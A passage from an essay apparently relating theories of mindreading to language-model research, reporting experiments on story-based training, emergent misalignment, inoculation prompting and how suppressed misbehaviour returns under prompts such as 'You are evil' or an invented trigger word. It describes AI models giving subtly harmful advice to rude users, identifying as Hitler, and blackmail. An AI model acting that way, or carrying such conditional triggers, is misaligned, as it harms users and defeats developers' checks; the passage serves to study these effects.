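| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Logic puzzles and comforting books and films did not appear in the stories, so the model had learned something broader than a taste for spreadsheets. This is closest to a copied motive among the four outcomes in the chocolate example, because the Assistant chose spreadsheets for itself and nothing suggests it wanted the people in the stories to have more of them. But it only said what it would choose, as Nora might on a questionnaire.

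In another experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about helpful people. In 100 of them, the helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without those 100 stories, the figure for rude users was 0.9 percent.

The Assistant also took more from characters who resembled it, as Hume would have expected. When helpful characters habitually talked about bees in certain situations and dismissive ones talked about crows, or the other way around, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 percent. But when the researchers told the trained model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive characters' habit, which suggests that it had learned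 both habits and showed the one that fit the character it was playing.

A theory-theorist could explain this result too. The model may have learned a generalization about helpful people, such as that they talk about bees when somebody tells them not to do something, and applied it to the Assistant because the Assistant is helpful. A person could hold such a belief about herself without acting on it, as when Nora decides that she likes chocolate and then turns down half a bar. This is less likely in a language model, because it writes the Assistant's replies with the same network that predicts what a character like the Assistant would say. A mistaken generalization about the Assistant can therefore lead the Assistant to behave that way. So a theory of other people could change a model's behavior without any pretend desires.

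Data like this may be hard to screen for. *Story Imprinting* used two other language models to check the spreadsheet stories and removed any that openly stated a preference, but the remaining stories still changed the Assistant's choices.

### Modeling a character or learning to be one

All of these training experiments face the objection that the model learns to produce the behavior, not merely to model somebody who behaves that way. Betley and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o to write flawed code as the Assistant. If a waiter spent a month giving customers bad advice and then became careless about everything, we wouldn't attribute the change to his understanding of bad waiters. To show that modeling another's values changes one's own motives, the spillover has to come from modeling someone else.

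The objection is strong against emergent misalignment but weaker against the stories. No helper in the spreadsheet stories chose a task or stated a preference, so the Assistant's choices can't be copies of anything it practiced writing. It had to pick up the preference from details such as fingers pausing over a keyboard. The researchers also trained a model directly on stories, without a user asking the Assistant to write them. That model also picked up more from characters who resembled the role it was playing.

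But the models still learned to write every word of the stories. For a language model, predicting a character's next word and writing it are almost the same task, and differ mainly in whether anyone uses the output. A person can predict what someone will say without saying it, as Maya does when she works out Tom's order and stays silent. She would be more like a language model if she could predict the order only by placing it aloud. The evidence from language models may therefore apply better to method acting than to everyday mindreading.

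Sturgeon and colleagues show that a model can learn to perform a character with little change in what it represents as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each historical person, and compared it with a version that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice. They placed statements on a scale where 0 is typical of those the model represents as false and 1 of those it represents as true. The historical characters' false beliefs rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14 percent of the time when challenged. In the misaligned model, falsehoods that excused or denied historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 percent of the time.

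The two models faced different statements, so the comparison isn't exact. A third method, which trained the model more deeply on each character's outlook, fell in between on the internal measure (0.12) but led the model to defend the character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time. Giving the lighter character as much training data as the misaligned model received did not eliminate the difference. How much the model performs a character therefore seems to matter less than which views the training leads it to treat as its own. The model that played Darwin also had a prompt telling it that it was Darwin, which may have acted as a mark.

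An experiment closer to those on patience would train a model only to answer questions about which option a character would pick, then ask the Assistant to pick for itself. As in those experiments, a comparison group could learn to predict the output of a formula instead of a character's choices.

### Inoculation as quarantine

Developers already use a method that resembles Goldman's marks. *Inoculation prompting*, which two groups described in October 2025, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The developers remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. The instruction is meant to account for the bad behavior, so that training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

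In one of the two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, but wanted it to learn only the playfulness. When they asked for brief answers during training and dropped the request afterward, the model was almost as playful as one trained without the request, but showed almost none of the brevity. The other paper applied the method to flawed code. Models trained this way gave few or no malicious answers, either without special instructions or with a standard prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

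But the unwanted behavior is still in the model. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts that mentioned writing code, even secure code, did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which training data led models to identify as Hitler. After inoculation, none did so by default, and the rate of misaligned answers was 2 percent, compared with 11 percent without inoculation. Restoring the inoculation prompt made the models identify as Hitler 90 percent of the time, and some other prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13 percent.

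The mark also seems cruder than the ones simulation theorists have in mind. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers invented a word to label unsafe training material and put that word in the model's instructions as a quarantine tag. Every later prompt they tried with the word increased misalignment. Even telling the model that it was *not* in the situation the word described often brought out the behavior. The presence of the word mattered more than the meaning of the sentence. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation, finding that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behavior the more closely its activations resemble those of the original inoculation prompt.

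Quarantine in these models therefore means that they use what they have learned only when a condition is met, and a wide range of situations can meet it. If human quarantine worked this way, Maya could simulate Tom for years and never want gnocchi at home, but order it whenever she sat in his favorite restaurant. An experiment that tested her only at home would find no spillover.

### Good values spill over too

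These mechanisms don't inherently favor bad values. The same kind of training that made other models worse improved Tice and colleagues' models when the documents described well-behaved AI, and steering toward calm prevented blackmail as effectively as steering toward desperation promoted it. Wang and colleagues also reversed emergent misalignment in a model trained on flawed code. After training on just 120 examples of secure code, it gave almost no malicious answers, and the same amount of good health advice worked nearly as well. Qureshi's 2026 summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, includes the suggestion that the effects of narrow training on good behavior may also spread, as "emergent alignment".

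Which characters' values spill over into the Assistant may depend on which characters the text makes most like it. In *Story Imprinting*, GPT-4.1 was trained on stories in which people argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. The two groups otherwise differed only in whether they had a sweatshirt, cup or similar object from an elite university or a less prestigious one. The model favored future generations in 55 percent of its answers to open questions when the elite characters argued for that side, and in 21 percent when they argued for the present. The quality of the arguments did not cause this difference, so a developer who hoped to teach good values through stories could easily teach the values of the wrong character.

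A copied motive is also different from concern for others, as with Nora and the chocolate. A model that absorbs a kind character's love of spreadsheets would gain that concern only if it also absorbed the character's kindness.
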